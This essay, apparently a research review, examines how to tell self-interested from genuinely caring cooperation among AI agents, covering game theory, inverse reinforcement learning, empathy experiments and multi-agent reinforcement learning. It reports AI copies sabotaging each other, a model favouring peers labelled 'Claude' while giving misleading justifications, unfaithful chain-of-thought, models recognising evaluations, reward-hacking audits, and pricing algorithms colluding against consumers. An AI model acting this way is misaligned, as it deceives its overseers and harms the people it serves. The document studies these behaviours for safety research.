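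Two selfish agents that know they will play exactly ten rounds score 10 each. If both visibly rewrote their goals so that they wanted to keep an agreement to cooperate, they would score 30 each. They would keep the agreement even in the last round, when breaking it would gain 2 points. Each agent would change its goals for a selfish reason but end up with an unselfish motive. It would not want to change back, because its old goals would lead it to break the agreement.

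It is hard for an agent to prove that it has come to value cooperation for its own sake, because an agent would gain most by convincing others that it had changed while secretly keeping an exception for cases where defecting would benefit it greatly. As with programs that read each other's code, the other agents would have to trust that the system they inspected is the one that will act, and that its developers will not reverse the change.

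Two agents could go further and replace themselves with one agent that pursues both their goals. Suppose the diamond maker and the paperclip maker are equally strong and want the same ten processors. Each has diminishing returns, with *x* processors worth √*x* to it. A fight would destroy two processors and give the winner the other eight. Each agent has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth half of √8, or 1.41, to it on average. A merged agent that gave both goals equal weight would split the ten evenly, which is worth √5, or 2.24, to each. Unequal agents could agree on unequal weights. In an example from an online discussion, a large paperclip-making mind absorbs a small staple maker and from then on cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples.

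A merger replaces a bargain between rivals with a single set of final goals, so there is no longer an agreement to break. But weighting both sides' goals doesn't guarantee each side a share. If both makers had constant returns and diamonds took slightly fewer resources to make, a merged agent that weighted the two goals equally would put all ten processors into diamonds. Merging also requires goals explicit enough to combine, and it is unclear whether today's language models have such goals. Developers can average the parameters of two neural networks, but this is not the same as averaging their goals. People partly merge their goals when they come to care about friends and family, or set up firms that serve several owners.

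### Would competition among AIs produce cooperative values?

In a keynote at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition among many AIs could produce values beyond the drive to gain resources and multiply, which some writers fear is all that would survive. Human values, he argued, came out of harsh competition in which groups that cooperated beat individuals who fought one another. On this account, affection holds allies together, anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy leads them to stop any one member from becoming too powerful. Societies of AIs would face similar problems and might arrive at similar values.

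Millidge's argument requires agents to have roughly equal power, chances to gain from working together, good communication, memories of how others behaved, and a limited ability to calculate. The limit matters because a rule such as "do not steal" sums up the game theory for minds that cannot work out every case. An AI that could always find the best moment to defect would not need the rule. Millidge doubts that AIs will meet all these conditions. Some may become far stronger than the rest, and AIs that each want only one thing would have less to trade than people do. If AIs could read each other's minds, they might cooperate so reliably that values for preventing betrayal would disappear.

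One commenter objected that this confuses friendship with useful habits, which people drop as soon as they stop being useful. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years and switched when someone suggested a better one. An AI that had merely learned that cooperation is usually useful would drop it just as easily. A capable AI could work out when its partners were useful without an inborn liking for them, which evolution gave animals partly because they could not make that calculation.

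Frank's argument and the envelope game provide a partial answer. An AI that is good at calculating when to defect is a partner to avoid, however intelligent it is, unless it can hide that it is doing so. Competition would therefore favour real commitment among AIs that can inspect each other, and a convincing imitation of it among AIs that cannot.

Another objection was that AIs might be trustworthy and even affectionate among themselves but exclude humans. Someone in the discussion, apparently Millidge, agreed that AIs' cooperation need not involve humans or match what people consider good. In the loyalty example, general cooperation was beneficial only when outsiders could withhold their own cooperation, and humans may have little to withhold from much more capable AIs.

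Heylighen disputes that this evolutionary story fits language models at all. Living things have values because they must keep themselves alive, whereas a language model takes its goals from a user's prompt and has no drive to survive or compete. It does absorb human values from its training text. If so, its cooperative tendencies could come from human evolution and culture without any competition among AIs. Models without a drive to compete can still come into conflict, however. Conflicting instructions were enough to make the three Claude copies sabotage each other over a codebase.

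## What evidence could tell the two apart?

To find out why an agent cooperated, an observer usually starts with a record of what it did, but the same record can fit many combinations of goals and beliefs. The agent may have wanted its partner to succeed, expected a favour in return, or wrongly believed that someone was tracking whether it cooperated.

### Many motives for one record

Suppose an agent has cooperated in every round with a GRIM partner, which defects forever after a single defection. Patience or concern for the partner could explain this. The table gives the lowest value of *d* at which agents with different degrees of concern keep cooperating, where *d* is the worth of a point in the next round compared with one now.

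| Weight on the partner's points | Lowest *d* at which the agent cooperates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 2/3 | 0 |

A perfect record of cooperation rules out only agents that care too little about both the future and their partner's points. A wholly selfish agent with a *d* of 0.6 would leave the same record as an agent that ignores the future but puts a weight of 0.7 on its partner's points.

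Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function, a score for each situation it can be in, from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions that fit an observed way of acting in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. A policy π, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, is the best one for a reward function *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

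(*P*<sub>π</sub> − *P*<sub>a</sub>)(*I* − *dP*<sub>π</sub>)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

*P*<sub>π</sub> and *P*<sub>a</sub> are tables of the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the policy and under action *a*, respectively. *I* is the identity matrix, and (*I* − *dP*<sub>π</sub>)⁻¹*R* is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation by following the policy. The condition means that changing the action would not lead to better situations on average.

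A reward function that is 0 everywhere fits any observed behavior, because it makes every action equally good. Infinitely many other reward functions may fit too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that several reward functions can fit even an unlimited amount of the same kind of data, so collecting more of it doesn't show which one is correct.

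Observing choices in new environments can help. Amin and Singh show that some reward functions lead to the same choices in every environment, so nobody needs to tell them apart. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations always lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Other reward functions lead to the same choices in one environment but different choices in another. An experimenter who is free to design the environments can distinguish these with surprisingly few experiments.

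With the GRIM partner, the experimenter could announce a last round and vary how many points the agent would give up by cooperating. If cooperating gives the partner 3 points, an agent that puts a weight of *a* on its partner's points will cooperate as long as it gives up no more than 3*a* points. Each trial can halve the range of possible weights, so seven trials would be enough to estimate a weight between 0 and 1 to within 0.01.

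### Goals and planners

The seven trials work only if the agent always chooses the best action for its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a goal plus a planner, the process that turns the goal into actions. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, any goal fits any behaviour. An agent that cooperates in a last round might fit any of these descriptions:

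- It wants its partner to do well and picks the best action for that.
- It wants its partner to do badly and picks the worst action for that.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces cooperation regardless of the goal.
- It wants only to perform the act of cooperating, and does so.

The second description is absurd, but no behaviour can rule it out, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves every action the same. Scientists often settle such cases by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and found that this doesn't help, because reversing the goal and the planner makes the program barely longer. Descriptions with no real goal are among the simplest, while a realistic account of someone's goals and biases probably needs a longer program.

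They conclude that observers have to make assumptions about which goals and mistakes are likely. People seem to share many such assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about each other's motives. It is less clear which assumptions suit an AI agent. The third description is a serious possibility for a language model, because training can produce a habit of helping. But researchers can know how developers trained the model, and they can rerun it from the same point with one detail changed.

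### Elaine and the electric shocks

Psychologists faced the same problem when studying why people help each other. Daniel Batson proposed that empathy makes people want to help someone for that person's sake. But watching someone suffer is unpleasant, so people might help only to end their own discomfort.

In a 1981 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. The broadcast was actually a recording, and Elaine was working with the researchers. After two trials, she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the watching student to take her place.

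Batson's team gave each student a questionnaire, supposedly Elaine's, that showed values either very similar to the student's own or very different. Similarity was meant to raise empathy. The team also told some students that they could leave if they refused to help, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused. Students who only wanted to stop feeling bad should leave if they can, while students who wanted Elaine's suffering to end should help either way. The table shows how many agreed to take the shocks.

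| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |

Being able to leave easily made a large difference only to students who had little in common with Elaine. In a later version, the researchers warned students that the shocks would be clearly painful. Even students who felt empathy then tended to leave when they could, which suggests that any concern they had was weaker than their wish to avoid pain.

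Critics have since offered several other explanations:

- Leaving the room may not end the distress, because people expect to go on thinking about the victim. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 and found that empathy led to helping even when people expected to forget easily.
- People may fear disapproval. Batson's team asked students to befriend a lonely student called Janet, and used sealed envelopes to convince some of them that nobody would know if they refused. Students who felt empathy offered more help even in secret.
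- People may fear punishment by God, who can see into sealed envelopes. The encyclopedia's authors note that Batson's experiments do not rule this out.
- People may be following a social norm or a habit, with no further desire behind it.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised a different challenge in 1997, when they asked students to imagine that a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative had lost their home. The students' willingness to help depended on how much "oneness" they felt with the person, and empathy predicted nothing further once the researchers accounted for oneness. Batson's team criticised the methods and found a role for empathy in their own experiments. In a 2018 study with 680 participants, McAuliffe and colleagues also confirmed that empathy leads to helping, but did not establish why.

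People rarely believe that they are literally someone else. Miyazono and Inarimori (2021), in *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification*, suggest that oneness means thinking of oneself and the other person as "we". Helping would then be altruistic at the level of the individual, who gives something up for another, but egoistic at the level of the group.

Batson's method rules out selfish explanations one at a time, so the strength of its conclusion depends on how complete the list of explanations is, and researchers are still adding to it after four decades.

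### Six changes that could separate the motives

Researchers can use the same method on AI agents. The table lists six changes to an agent's situation. For each change, it gives what each explanation predicts and a rival explanation that would still be possible if the agent behaved as the concern explanation predicts.

| Change | Cooperation is only useful | The agent cares about its partner | Rival that remains |
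|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the last round | Defects in that round | Cooperates | The agent doubts that the round is the last |
| Hide the agent's choice | Stops, if it wanted a good reputation | Continues | The agent suspects a hidden observer |
| Use a partner who cannot repay | Stops | Continues | The agent follows a learned rule about helping the weak |
| Raise the cost of helping | Stops when the cost exceeds the expected return | Stops when the cost exceeds the weighted gain to the partner | The partner's gain makes the agent expect a larger return |
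| Replace the partner with an equally useful one | Treats both alike | May help one more than the other | The agent trusts one of them more |
| Give the agent a goal that the partner cannot serve | Stops | Continues | The agent helps out of habit |

These predictions assume that the agent's concern is strong enough to outweigh what it gives up. The predictions are also different when two agents share a final goal, such as preserving a forest, but do not care about each other. Each will help a partner that cannot repay it, as long as the help benefits the forest. If researchers replace one agent's wish to preserve the forest with another goal, that agent will stop cooperating, even though its earlier cooperation was terminal. The last test therefore has to change some other goal, such as the agent's wish for more computing time.

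An experimenter can't distinguish concern for a partner from self-interest just by raising the number of points an agent must give up to help, because both kinds of agent eventually stop. Something else has to vary too, such as how much the partner gains. An agent that values its partner's points half as much as its own will give up to 1.5 points to bring its partner 3, and up to 3 points to bring it 6. A selfish agent that sees a 60% chance of getting back a favour worth 2 points will give up to 1.2 points in both cases. Giving up more when the partner gains more therefore suggests concern, unless the agent expects a more grateful partner to return a larger favour. An agent that helps out of fixed habit would respond to neither change.

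A failure to help also needs careful interpretation. In a dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has no say, so the first player can't expect repayment. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports that encouraging people to take the recipient's perspective did not make them give more. By contrast, *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* reports that people gave away over 70% of their money after seeing the recipient suffer. It attributes the low giving in earlier work partly to the recipients, who were charities or fictitious characters. An AI agent that doesn't help may likewise have found its partner's need unconvincing.

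Combining the changes gives stronger evidence. An agent might cooperate in the last round because it doubts that the round is really the last, but that doubt wouldn't explain why it also helps an anonymous stranger who can never repay it. It might still do both out of habit, so the experimenter would also have to vary how much the agent gives up by helping and how much its partner gains.

### Selfish planners and loyal group members

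The six changes do not settle a harder case, raised in the debate about the July 2026 sacrifices, which is how to tell a selfish planner from a loyal causal reasoner. The selfish planner cares only about its own result but keeps to any plan it would have agreed to in advance, as if choosing for all copies at once. The loyal causal reasoner cares about the whole group but considers only what its own action will cause.

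In the earlier example, one of 100 agents gives up its chance of passing an evaluation so that the others' chances rise from 20% to 50%. If a fair lottery picks that agent, the selfish planner's own chance rises from 20% to 49.5%. The loyal agent approves because the expected number of passes rises from 20 to 49.5. When every agent has the same prospects, each agent's chance of passing is the expected number of passes divided by the number of agents, so whatever raises one raises the other. Both kinds of agent therefore support the same sacrifices.

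The earlier test in which a benefactor rolls a die breaks this tie by asking for work after a 6, when it can no longer help anyone. Suppose the benefactor's help after any other roll, which it gives only to groups that it predicts would do this work, is worth 3 points to each agent, and the work costs each agent 1. Before the roll, being willing to work after a 6 is worth

5/6 × 3 − 1/6 × 1 = 2.33 points

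to each agent. Once the die has landed on 6, the work costs 1 point and brings nothing, so selfish planners still do it but loyal causal reasoners refuse.

However, the die shows how agents reason, not what they want, because agents that care about the group and keep to advance plans would also work after a 6. A second test could use an unfair lottery to examine their goals. Suppose an agent learns that it has a 70% chance of having to make the sacrifice. Its chance of passing under the plan is 0.3 × 50% = 15%, which is worse than the 20% it has without the plan, so a selfish planner would never have agreed. The group can still expect 49.5 passes, so an agent that cares about the group would go ahead.

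| Agent | Works after a 6 | Makes the sacrifice if it loses the unfair lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, causal reasoner | No | No |
| Selfish, keeps to advance plans | Yes | No |
| Loyal, causal reasoner | No | Yes |
| Loyal, keeps to advance plans | Yes | Yes |

Together, the tests separate all four, provided the selfish planner considers only what it would have agreed to once it knew its odds. A planner that considers what it would have agreed to before learning which agent would get the bad odds would also make the sacrifice, and so would look loyal. Evidential reasoners complicate the die test because they also refuse after a 6, even though they cooperate with a twin for selfish reasons.

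The agents must also believe that the benefactor can predict them. In the original proposal, the work was mining Bitcoin and the reward was help cheating on an evaluation, so a well-behaved agent might refuse regardless of its decision theory. A fair version would use a harmless task and a legitimate reward.

### Reading an agent's reasons

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they act. This may give more direct evidence of their motives, such as a model writing that it expects a favour or is sorry for its partner, but models often leave out what influenced them. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into questions. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

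Newer models also fail to mention influences on how they treat other agents. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 shared resources more readily with a peer labelled "Claude", whichever model the peer really was. When it shared with such a peer, it said in 76% of sessions that it did so to maximise efficiency. When the label named another model, it justified keeping resources in 87% of sessions by saying it needed to focus on its own task. Across the study's settings, Claude acknowledged a bias towards Claude recipients 10% of the time and denied it 3% of the time. In most transcripts, it did not mention the recipient's identity. The researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning for every model except Kimi, so the full versions may have contained more.

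If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a motive, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacked it. A stated kind motive is also weak evidence if the model expects people to read the reasoning. A detailed plan to cooperate until the ninth round and then defect is stronger evidence, especially if the model follows it, because a model has little to gain by inventing such a plan. Written reasoning is also more informative about long calculations that a model cannot do without writing them down.

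A model's goals are hard to judge from its text. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) had one language model score another's answers for signs of subgoals such as avoiding shutdown. The share of answers with such signs rose from 25% to 46% early in reinforcement learning and then fell to 12%. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% when the share was highest. Alparslan and colleagues add that a positive score doesn't establish that the scored model has that subgoal.

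Researchers can also look inside the network for patterns of activity that represent, say, the partner's distress or the prospect of future rounds. Finding such a pattern shows only that the model has the information, so researchers can then suppress the pattern to test whether it affects the model's choice. If suppressing the representation of future rounds stops the model from helping but doesn't otherwise impair it, the model was probably helping for the sake of later gains.

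Batson's team did something similar with people. They gave students a dummy capsule before a news report about Katie Banks, a woman whose parents had died. Among students who then imagined how Katie felt, those who believed the capsule would make them agitated helped less, probably because they attributed their feelings to the capsule instead of concern for her. Interventions on a network can be far more precise, but they still depend on researchers having correctly identified what a pattern represents and on the suppression not disturbing anything else.

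### When the agent suspects a test

A selfish model that suspects a test may cooperate even when the experimenters announce the last round or hide its choice, because it thinks someone may still be watching. Suppose the model would lose 2 points by cooperating in the last round, but thinks there is a 10% chance that its developer is watching and will reward cooperation with something worth 25 points. The expected reward is 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points it would lose, so the model cooperates.

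*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real use much better than chance, although not as well as people. Cassel and colleagues found that models mentioned being in a test in fewer than 1% of transcripts, but they still expect that awareness of testing may have affected the results. The low figure is not very reassuring, because models often fail to mention other influences on their behavior.

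A model that suspects it is being tested can look more selfish than it is, as well as more cooperative. It may recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma and give the textbook answer, which is to defect, although it would help another system in a real job queue. More realistic settings reduce both problems. Researchers can also vary how artificial the same scenario looks and check whether the model's behaviour changes. A test the model recognises can still be useful, because models sometimes mistake real work for a test, and their behaviour under suspicion is then part of their behaviour in use.

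### Models with a known motive

Researchers can check their methods on models whose motives they know. They might train three models that cooperate equally often in ordinary games. The first would earn rewards for raising the group's total score, even when doing so lowered its own. The second would earn rewards only for its own score, in games long enough for cooperation to raise it. The third would learn to cooperate by copying examples, without any reward. A separate team that did not know which model was which would try to identify them using the six changes, the models' written reasoning and their internal activity. If the team could not tell these models apart, its conclusions about an ordinary model would deserve little trust.

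Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind test of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), though not on cooperation. They trained a model to seek high scores from the programs that grade answers during training, including by exploiting those programs' errors, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could talk to the model and study its internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed.

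The same approach could check the die test. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, training on twin dilemmas made Kimi K2.6 more sympathetic to causal reasoning. If the die test measures what it should, the trained model should be less willing than the original to work after a 6.

These checks are somewhat circular. Rewarding a model for the group's total may produce concern for the group, but it may also produce a wish for reward or a habit of sharing, so researchers would first have to confirm the motive in situations unlike those in training. A motive they install on purpose may also be simpler than whatever mixture ordinary training produces, and so easier to find.

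## What have experiments with reinforcement learning agents shown?

Researchers who train a simple agent from scratch choose whether to reward it only for its own results or also for those of other agents, so they know part of the reason it cooperates. The agent also isn't trained on human writing, so it can't be imitating people.

A training reward isn't the same as a goal. Training uses the reward to adjust the agent, and afterwards the agent acts on whatever those adjustments produced, such as a table of prices or a small neural network that turns what the agent sees into a move. Below, "selfish" describes an agent's reward, not its motive.

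### Agents that learn side by side

In the simplest set-up, each agent learns independently and treats the others as part of its surroundings. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this usually ends in mutual defection. Early in training, both agents move almost at random, so neither reciprocates and defection scores higher. Once both have learned to defect, an agent that cooperates loses points.

Independent learners are less predictable in more complex environments. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied games in which cooperating is a course of action rather than a single move. They call such a game a sequential social dilemma if the average rewards from the cooperative and uncooperative courses of action satisfy the conditions for a social dilemma.

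In the Gathering game, two agents earn a point for each apple they collect. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits temporarily remove the other agent from the game. Firing earns no points, so its only benefit is leaving more apples for the shooter. Agents trained where apples were scarce fired often, while those trained where apples grew back quickly fired much less.

Patience makes cooperation worthwhile in the game against GRIM, but in Gathering more patient agents were more aggressive, because removing a rival benefits an agent only later. Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the fact that aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than collecting apples peacefully. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one catches the prey. Hunting together took more skill than hunting alone,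 and agents with larger networks cooperated more.

An agent may therefore be peaceful only because it failed to learn how to fight. Leibo and colleagues note that the type of learning they used is a leading theory of how animals form habits, and that their model covers only cooperation that arises "by habit".

### Learning to influence a partner's learning

An independent learner ignores the fact that its partner is learning too. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, added this fact to the learning rule. Their method, LOLA, changes agent 1's policy at each step by

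*δ*∇₁*V*₁ + *δη*(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂.

*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the total rewards the two agents can expect. ∇₁ and ∇₂ measure how a quantity changes when agent 1's or agent 2's policy changes slightly. The step sizes *δ* and *η* set how fast agent 1 learns and how fast it assumes agent 2 learns.

The first term is ordinary learning, which moves agent 1 towards whatever raises its own reward if agent 2 doesn't change. The second term multiplies ∇₂*V*₁, which is how a change in agent 2 would affect agent 1's reward, by ∇₁∇₂*V*₂, which is how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 will learn. This product moves agent 1 towards policies that lead agent 2 to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1.

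In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this favours reciprocity. Suppose both agents almost always defect. With the payoffs used here, agent 2 loses about 1 point if it cooperates once. If agent 1 responds to cooperation by cooperating 40% of the time, agent 2 can defect in the next round and expect an extra 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points. With a *d* of 0.9, these are worth 1.44 points now, which is more than agent 2 lost, so it learns to cooperate more. An ordinary learner in agent 1's position would let the 40% fall, because it loses points in each round it cooperates. A LOLA learner raises it, because it gets 3 or 4 more points in a round when its partner cooperates.

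Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. The table shows the average reward per round.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA learner and ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA learners | −1.04 | −1.04 |

An agent does better by using LOLA whichever kind of partner it has. In a separate set of 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners played tit for tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. Neither agent's reward depended on how well its partner did, so each cooperated only because its partner was useful to it.

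These agents knew each other's exact policies. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents without this knowledge in the Coin Game, where an agent gains a point for taking any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA learners took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could see the partner's policy, and about 60% when they had to estimate it from the partner's behaviour.

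The rule also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

### Pricing algorithms that avoid competition

Ordinary independent learners can also end up cooperating in ways that harm everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that repeatedly choose among 15 prices. Each firm's algorithm kept a table estimating the long-run profit of every price, given both firms' prices in the previous period. It updated the table by trial and error and experimented less over time. The algorithms could not communicate, and each was rewarded only for its own profit.

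Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0 (normal competition) to 1 (the firms acting as a monopoly). Across a wide range of settings, the algorithms averaged between 0.7 and 0.9. Reaching these levels typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

The researchers forced one algorithm to undercut its rival for a single period to test whether the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, since high prices alone don't show this. The rival then cut its own price, and both returned to their earlier prices over the next few periods. From a shared price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, not far above the competitive price of 1.47. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the long-run profit of the algorithm that made it.

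Two other results fitted the theory of punishment. Algorithms with no memory of past prices could not punish anyone, and they priced almost competitively. When Calvano and colleagues lowered *d*, the weight placed on future profits, to 0.35, the score fell from above 0.8 to 0.16.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of algorithms and found the same response to a forced price cut. They then switched off learning and looked more closely at what the algorithms had learned:

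- When they forced one algorithm to raise its price, the rival usually responded with the same drop, although the rise had done it no harm.
- In 89% of pairs, the prices returned to the same resting point from every possible starting position, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.
- When an algorithm faced a GRIM partner that started out cooperating, it undercut that partner within four periods in 77% of cases and so lost the partner's cooperation for good.
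- An algorithm could have raised its long-run profit by 17.5% on average by using the best possible plan against its partner, which might undercut it more than once.

A single forced price cut was still unprofitable in 92% of pairs, so the response discouraged the simplest kind of defection. But the algorithms could have gained from better-planned defections, and kept prices high only because they stopped experimenting before they discovered this. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also built punishing strategies by hand in the same kind of table, which showed that the table could hold real punishment even though the algorithms had not learned it.

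This weakens the case that cooperation in these markets rests on a threat. The agents cooperated out of a shared habit that suited both of them, not because defecting would have lost them more than it gained. Nor did they care about each other, since nothing in training rewarded that. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) found that several textbook methods of experimenting with prices can lead to collusive-looking prices, even though each firm experiments independently.

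Other algorithms do seem to learn to punish. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), the algorithm learned to respond to a deviation with one period of competitive pricing. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer method that can reach high prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. In the others, the possible gains were typically only hundredths of a percent. Longer deviations are worth checking too, since those were the profitable ones in the 2026 audit.

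### Working out who the partner is

An agent in a simulated market may meet the same rival hundreds of thousands of times. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents that had to work out what kind of partner they were facing during a single game of 100 rounds.

Each agent was a sequence model, a neural network that reads the whole history of the game before choosing a move. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly generated fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had. Each learning agent's reward was its own score, yet pairs of them learned to cooperate.

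Weis and colleagues traced how this happened by training the agents in stages:

1. An agent that meets many fixed strategies learns to identify its current partner and switch to the best response within the game.
2. This flexibility makes the agent exploitable. A second agent trained against it learned extortion, which means making cooperation the first agent's best option while keeping a larger share of the points.
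3. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each one's attempt to extract cooperation made the other more cooperative, until both mostly cooperated.

Cooperation disappeared when the researchers removed the fixed strategies, and also when they told each agent at the start what kind of partner it had. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the partner can't influence how it adapts.

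These agents cooperated because each was trying to exploit the other and neither could. The same training would lead them to exploit a partner that always cooperates, since defecting is the best response to such a partner, but someone who saw only the later games might mistake their cooperation for consideration. The games also had a fixed length, which in theory gives selfish agents a reason to defect at the end. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as long enough to approximate an endless game for networks this small, but a more capable agent might learn to count the rounds.

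### Rewards for fairness and generosity

Researchers can also build concern for others directly into the reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that economists use to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of *N* agents, agent *i* receives

*r*ᵢ − (*α*/(*N* − 1)) Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − (*β*/(*N* − 1)) Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0),

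where *r*ᵢ is its own score, *r*ⱼ is another agent's score, and both sums run over all the other agents. The *α* term penalises the agent for being behind and the *β* term for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt.

Under the formula, an agent values its partner's points differently depending on who is ahead. With two agents, the one that is ahead values its own points at 1 − *β* and its partner's at *β*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, it therefore cooperates with a cooperative partner if *β* is at least 0.4, which is the same threshold as a weight of 2/3 on the partner's points, because 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. An agent that is behind gains from every point its partner loses, so it never cooperates with a partner that defects. An agent with a constant concern for its partner might, if the concern is strong enough.

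Hughes and colleagues tested these rewards with groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. In either game, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50. Groups of selfish agents did badly in both.

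Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly cleared the waste while the others ate. Envy worked best in Harvest, where a single envious agent protected the apples by fining agents that took too many, although the fines destroyed much of what the group gained. Both benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed the extra penalties, which suggests that guilt and envy helped mainly by giving agents an early warning of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

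In a version of the dictator game, one agent could press a button that sent all its uneaten apples to another agent. Selfish agents never pressed it, but guilty agents often did. Hope of repayment can't explain this, but the guilty agents received more reward when they pressed the button, so the result shows only that the reward had the intended effect on behaviour. In a similar game, envious agents took apples away from a richer agent even though they gained none themselves.

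McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a different measure, social value orientation, which comes from psychology. It describes how an agent would like rewards to be divided as an angle. The actual angle is

*θ* = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and the agent loses points in proportion to the gap between this angle and its target. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° calls for equal rewards, and 90° calls for everything to go to the others. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which played in changing groups of five. The table shows the average total reward in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest.

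| Population | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Agents with a target of 45° did little better than selfish ones, although McKee and colleagues call them prosocial. The formula may help explain this, because the angle depends only on how rewards are divided. Five agents with 1 apple each meet a 45° target as well as five agents with 100 each, so wanting equality is different from wanting others to do well.

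The comparison also somewhat favours the altruistic populations, because the researchers chose the penalty strength that worked best for those populations in tests. Even so, in populations where every agent had a target of 90°, a small share of the agents received most of the rewards.

### Team spirit

The most direct way to make agents work together is to give each one a share of the group's results. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI did this for OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 in teams of five characters. The system first calculated an individual reward *ρ*ᵢ for each character. It then trained the character on

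*r*ᵢ = (1 − *τ*)*ρ*ᵢ + *τρ̄*,

where *ρ̄* is the team's average reward and *τ* is a setting called team spirit. At 0, each character receives only its own reward. At 1, all five receive the average.

Team spirit (*τ*) sets how much each teammate's reward counts relative to a character's own. The character's own reward is multiplied by 1 − *τ* + *τ*/5 and each teammate's by *τ*/5, so the relative weight is *τ*/(5 − 4*τ*). At a team spirit of 0.5, this weight is only 1/6. A character lost 1 point for dying, and a teammate gained 3 points for collecting 500 gold. Ignoring the game's other rewards, a death that lets a teammate collect this gold gives the character that died a net gain only if team spirit is above about 0.71.

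OpenAI's goal was a team spirit of 1, meaning fully shared rewards, but it found that a lower value early in training gave each character a clearer signal about its own play. Rewards were shared only within the team, and the reward function subtracted the opposing team's average reward. Training of this kind can produce agents that help their teammates and work against everyone else.

### Five agents and a shared score

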